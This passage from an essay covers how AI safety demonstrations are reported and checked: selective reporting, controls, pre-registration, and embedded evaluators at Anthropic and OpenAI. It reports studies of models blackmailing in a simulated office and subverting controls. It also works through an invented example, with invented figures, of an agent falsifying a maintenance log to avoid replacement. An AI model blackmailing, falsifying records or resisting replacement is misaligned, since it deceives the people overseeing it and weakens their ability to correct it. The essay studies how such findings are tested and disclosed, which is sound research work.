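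Disclosure can also make bias worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people estimate the value of jars of coins with help from advisers who had seen the jars more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When these advisers had to disclose their incentive, they exaggerated more, and the estimators did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. A researcher who has declared a policy aim may also feel free to press her case harder, so declaring a motive is a poor substitute for publishing the record of the experiment.

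### Doubts that a demonstration cannot reach

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that some people will not change their minds even after seeing a demonstration they fully trust, because the result does not surprise them. A knowledgeable sceptic can look at the code and training data and reply that the system would obviously behave that way.

By Bayes' theorem, the sceptic may be right. If he thought the result was 95% likely whether or not AI was dangerous, seeing it should not change his estimate of the danger. Or he may doubt the danger because he expects companies to test their systems properly, or governments to step in before anything goes badly wrong. An experiment on a model in a simulated office provides no evidence about either.

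Byrnes suggests telling such a sceptic that the demonstration is for other people, who did not expect the behaviour, and ideally quoting some who had said it would not happen. He also warns that a result can seem obvious only in hindsight. Researchers could check for this by describing the scenario to sceptics beforehand and asking them to write down their predictions. Someone who predicted a blackmail rate of 2% could not easily call a result of 96% obvious afterwards.

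### Practices within a study

The most useful practice against selective reporting is to publish the number of attempts and the scenarios that failed. Software can save every version of a prompt automatically, so keeping the record takes little effort. Deciding what counts as an attempt is harder, since a new draft may correct a typo or introduce a new plot. A log with the date, wording and result of each version lets readers judge which ones count. Nostalgebraist came close to this standard when he reported all three of his variants and how many times he had run each.

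Opponents can quote a published count, as Sacks did with his figure of 200. Publishing every failed script also puts more test material on the internet, where future models may learn from it. Instead, a team could give the scripts to an outside reviewer and publish only the counts.

Control conditions address the suspicion that a result would have been the same without its supposed cause. The main weakness of the 2023 studies on AI and biological weapons was that they lacked them. Controls can be expensive when the subjects are people. If 5% of volunteers complete a task without a chatbot and 10% complete it with one, researchers need about 430 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The total of about 860 is more than five times the number who took part in the 2025 laboratory trial. Running an email scenario 430 times with a threat and 430 times without it is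 far cheaper, so a team testing a model's behaviour has less excuse for omitting the comparison.

Pre-registration is the usual answer to suspicions that researchers changed their measure after seeing the data. Researchers file their question and method in a dated public record before they begin. Hong and colleagues did this for their laboratory trial, and World Weather Attribution's published protocol serves a similar purpose. Red teams cannot register a scenario they have not yet found, but they can search freely, fix the wording of the script they choose, and then register a prediction about how often it will work in fresh runs and on other models. Lynch's team did something similar without registration when it tried its prompts on models it had not used for tuning. Pre-registration reduces flexibility somewhat, since a team that notices something more interesting halfway through must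 label it as an unplanned finding.

Publishing null results helps a group answer the charge that it only ever finds danger. RAND published a null result from its first biological study, and World Weather Attribution published one on the drought in Madagascar. But such results may annoy a group's allies and help its opponents. They are most convincing when the group also publishes a list of every study it started.

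Publishing findings and proposals in separate documents makes it easier for readers to accept one and reject the other. The mirror life group put most of its evidence in a long technical report and its demands in a short article. Separation does not prevent selective reporting, however, and journalists will usually cover the two together. It can also become what Pielke calls stealth advocacy if the proposal appears a week later under another organisation's name.

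Working with critics addresses the suspicion that a small, like-minded group has checked only its own reasoning. Critics can insist on a comparison the group would not have thought of, and the finished study is harder to dismiss as propaganda. This takes time, and both sides must agree in advance on what would count against them. The Forecasting Research Institute tried something similar in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), which brought together 22 people with opposing views. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The two groups agreed on which developments by 2030 would be most informative, but neither moved much towards the other's view. This supports Byrnes's argument that much of the disagreement is about things no single test could show.

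Replication by outsiders is the best answer to a charge of fabrication, and it also shows whether a result depends on small details. Nostalgebraist's rerun somewhat weakened Anthropic's credibility on the 96% figure but confirmed that Claude would misbehave in a milder office scenario. A published script is not always enough for replication. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, pointed out that it may require access to a model's weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). She added that a weaker model may beat a stronger one if the software around it is better. A replication that changes this software could therefore fail even if the original result was sound.

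### Two reports without recommendations

An institution can separate findings from recommendations more reliably than one researcher can. The IPCC describes its reports as relevant to policy but not prescriptive. It assesses what different measures would achieve and leaves the choice to governments, which makes it an honest broker in Pielke's sense. The International AI Safety Report, whose first full edition appeared in January 2025, likewise makes no policy recommendations. It reviews the evidence on what advanced AI can do, what risks it poses and how developers might reduce them.

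Governments have more control over the wording of IPCC reports than over that of the International AI Safety Report. Their delegates approve the summary of each main IPCC report line by line. This is slow and gives every delegation a chance to weaken a sentence, but a government that has approved the text cannot easily call it propaganda later. About 30 countries nominated experts to advise on the AI report, while its writers kept control of the content. They can work faster, which matters because a year-old test of a model may be obsolete, but no government has to stand behind their wording.

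Neither body requires its scientists to be neutral in private. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the AI report, signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and a critic can cite that as evidence of bias. The rule against recommendations does not remove that bias, but having many contributors from different countries makes it harder for one person's opinion to decide the text.

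Some campaigners think such caution goes too far. When Bengio announced a short update to the AI report in October 2025, Connor Leahy, an AI safety campaigner, complained of "the complete absence (even downplay)" of superintelligence, existential risk and loss of control. The first full edition included a section on loss of control, so the complaint does not apply to the report as a whole. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, which quotes Leahy, gives a clearer example. About ten organisations, most of which had signed a call for limits on dangerous AI, named no specific risk in a joint submission to an international consultation because they feared officials would stop reading if they did. Omitting the risks, unlike omitting a recommendation, deprives readers of information they need to make up their own minds.

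Faults in the studies a review body examines can also carry over into its review. If laboratories publish only the demonstrations that succeed, even a careful summary of the published work will make dangerous behaviour look more common than it is.

### Who controls what outside evaluators publish

Outsiders cannot replicate a result that depends on a company's private records. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting evaluators work inside their offices. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety information would help malicious users or is commercially sensitive, so it would rather show that information to evaluators and let them publish their conclusions. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, sent six people. EconoTimes reports that their access is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic compares the evaluators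 to the examiners who work inside large banks.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in November. METR is studying OpenAI's largest training run of one type. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month study in which six staff examine whether models try to subvert the controls on them. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the non-profit will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but also plans to publish findings.

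| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | Anthropic cannot veto findings | Transluce controls its own report, but cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it in preset categories, and decides what falls within them | OpenAI can request it for confidential information; for Apollo, not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Delay | Not among the reported terms | OpenAI can request it |
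| Interviews with staff | Not among the reported terms | Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence before publishing what employees told it |
| Telling readers about limits | METR can disclose redactions and whether its findings depended on them | Apollo and Transluce can explain how restrictions affected their conclusions |

The lack of a general veto matters less than it seems to, because AI companies can still restrict what evaluators publish. Transluce cannot publish anything about a model that OpenAI keeps internal, so OpenAI in effect has a veto over findings about what may be the most dangerous systems. Transluce will, however, give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes there. Anthropic can remove the evidence for METR's conclusions, though it cannot suppress the conclusions themselves.

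Anthropic has already used this power. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR says that, for this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, rather than only a few preset categories.

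The number of redactions is a poor measure of openness, though. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had seen only the company's internal report. Evaluators with more access see more that a company wants to keep secret. Readers of the later assessment were shown less of the evidence, but its evaluators had seen far more of it.

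Evaluators can show their independence by disagreeing in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but says the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) published both the original and updated versions of an earlier review, with an appendix on the changes, so readers could see whether it had softened its criticism after talking to the company.

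Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that none of this makes METR independent enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. Social ties do not show that METR's conclusions are wrong, and in November it disagreed with Anthropic on the threshold. Anthropic's ability to withdraw access is a stronger objection, because METR has to think about future access whenever it considers publishing something damaging.

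OpenAI's critics were more concerned about access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praised the choice of assessors but said the programme did not give them the employee-like access that Sam Altman had promised. Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports similar complaints from safety researchers. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo was saying by early December that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps too much for it to reach a firm conclusion. At least the public learned of the problem before the study ended. Without the right to explain the limits on its work, Apollo might have had to publish an inconclusive report that readers mistook for reassurance.

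Embedded evaluators can do more to counter the suspicion that a company hides danger than the suspicion that it exaggerates danger to get regulation. Someone who believes the whole safety field is alarmist will expect METR to share Anthropic's bias. An evaluator with known doubts about AI risk would be more persuasive to that person, for the same reason that Sacks's concession about Mythos was more persuasive.

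Liam Byrne, who chairs a House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions in November. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) replied for the company that it could not give the committee the unredacted report, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". In the same letter, she cited METR's finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, called the findings serious, and mentioned Dario Amodei's proposals for AI safety legislation. The committee received a finding and a policy proposal from a company that would not let it see the evidence. Letting a few members or their technical advisers read the report in confidence might have protected the company's secrets and still given Parliament a way to check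 the findings.

### A disclosure for 200 drafts

Suppose that a laboratory tests whether an AI agent will falsify a maintenance log to avoid replacement. The team tries 200 drafts of the scenario and publishes one, and its members favour a law that would require a licence to train the largest models. With invented results, an adequate disclosure on the first page of the paper could read as follows:

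> We wrote 200 drafts of this scenario and ran each ten times on Model A, which falsified the log in 61 of the 2,000 runs. It never did so in 171 drafts, and it did so in one to four runs in 28 drafts. In the remaining draft it did so in nine runs, and we chose that draft because it produced the behaviour most often. The archive contains every draft and result. We then fixed the wording, registered our predictions and ran the scenario 100 more times. Model A falsified the log in 71 runs, and three models that we had not used for drafting did so in 64, 22 and 0 runs out of 100. When we removed only the threat of replacement, Model A did so in 3 runs out of 100. These results show that the behaviour can occur. We cannot say how often it occurs in ordinary use, because we did not measure how often real users create similar situations. A foundation that supports AI regulation paid for this work.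 All of us favoured a licensing law before we began, and we chose a scenario that legislators would understand. Our policy proposals are in a separate paper. A researcher who opposes licensing read our plan and the full archive, and we print her comments unedited.

Critics could no longer present the 200 drafts as something the team had concealed. They could still truthfully say that it took 200 attempts, but anyone who checked would find that 29 drafts had produced the behaviour at least once. The fresh runs also correct for the choice of the most successful draft, whose rate fell from 90% to 71%. A drop is expected because the best result among 200 drafts is usually due partly to luck.

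The comparison without the threat addresses the complaint that the model would have falsified the log anyway. The results on other models show that the behavior is not unique to Model A, though one of the three never misbehaved, so the team could not claim that all advanced models do this. The team also states its political aim on the first page, which answers the suspicion that it is hiding one. That may put off some readers, but the team would probably lose more if an opponent uncovered the aim later.

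Several objections would remain. The team could have tried another 100 drafts on a private computer and left them out of the archive. An outside evaluator with access to the laboratory's usage logs could check this, unless the team had used another account. Model A may also have treated the scenario as fiction, and fixing the wording does not rule that out. The 3% rate across all drafts is also not an estimate of the danger in ordinary use. It is probably too high, because the team wrote those drafts to provoke misconduct, but ordinary users may also create situations that the team never thought of.

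A journalist could still report only that an AI model falsified safety records 71% of the time. The team could make this less likely by stating the experiment's limits in the title and press release, though the headline would be duller. A legislator would also need to know whether licensing would prevent the behaviour, what it would cost smaller developers and whether compulsory testing would work just as well. The experiment provides no evidence on these questions, so a legislator could accept every number in the disclosure and still vote against the law.
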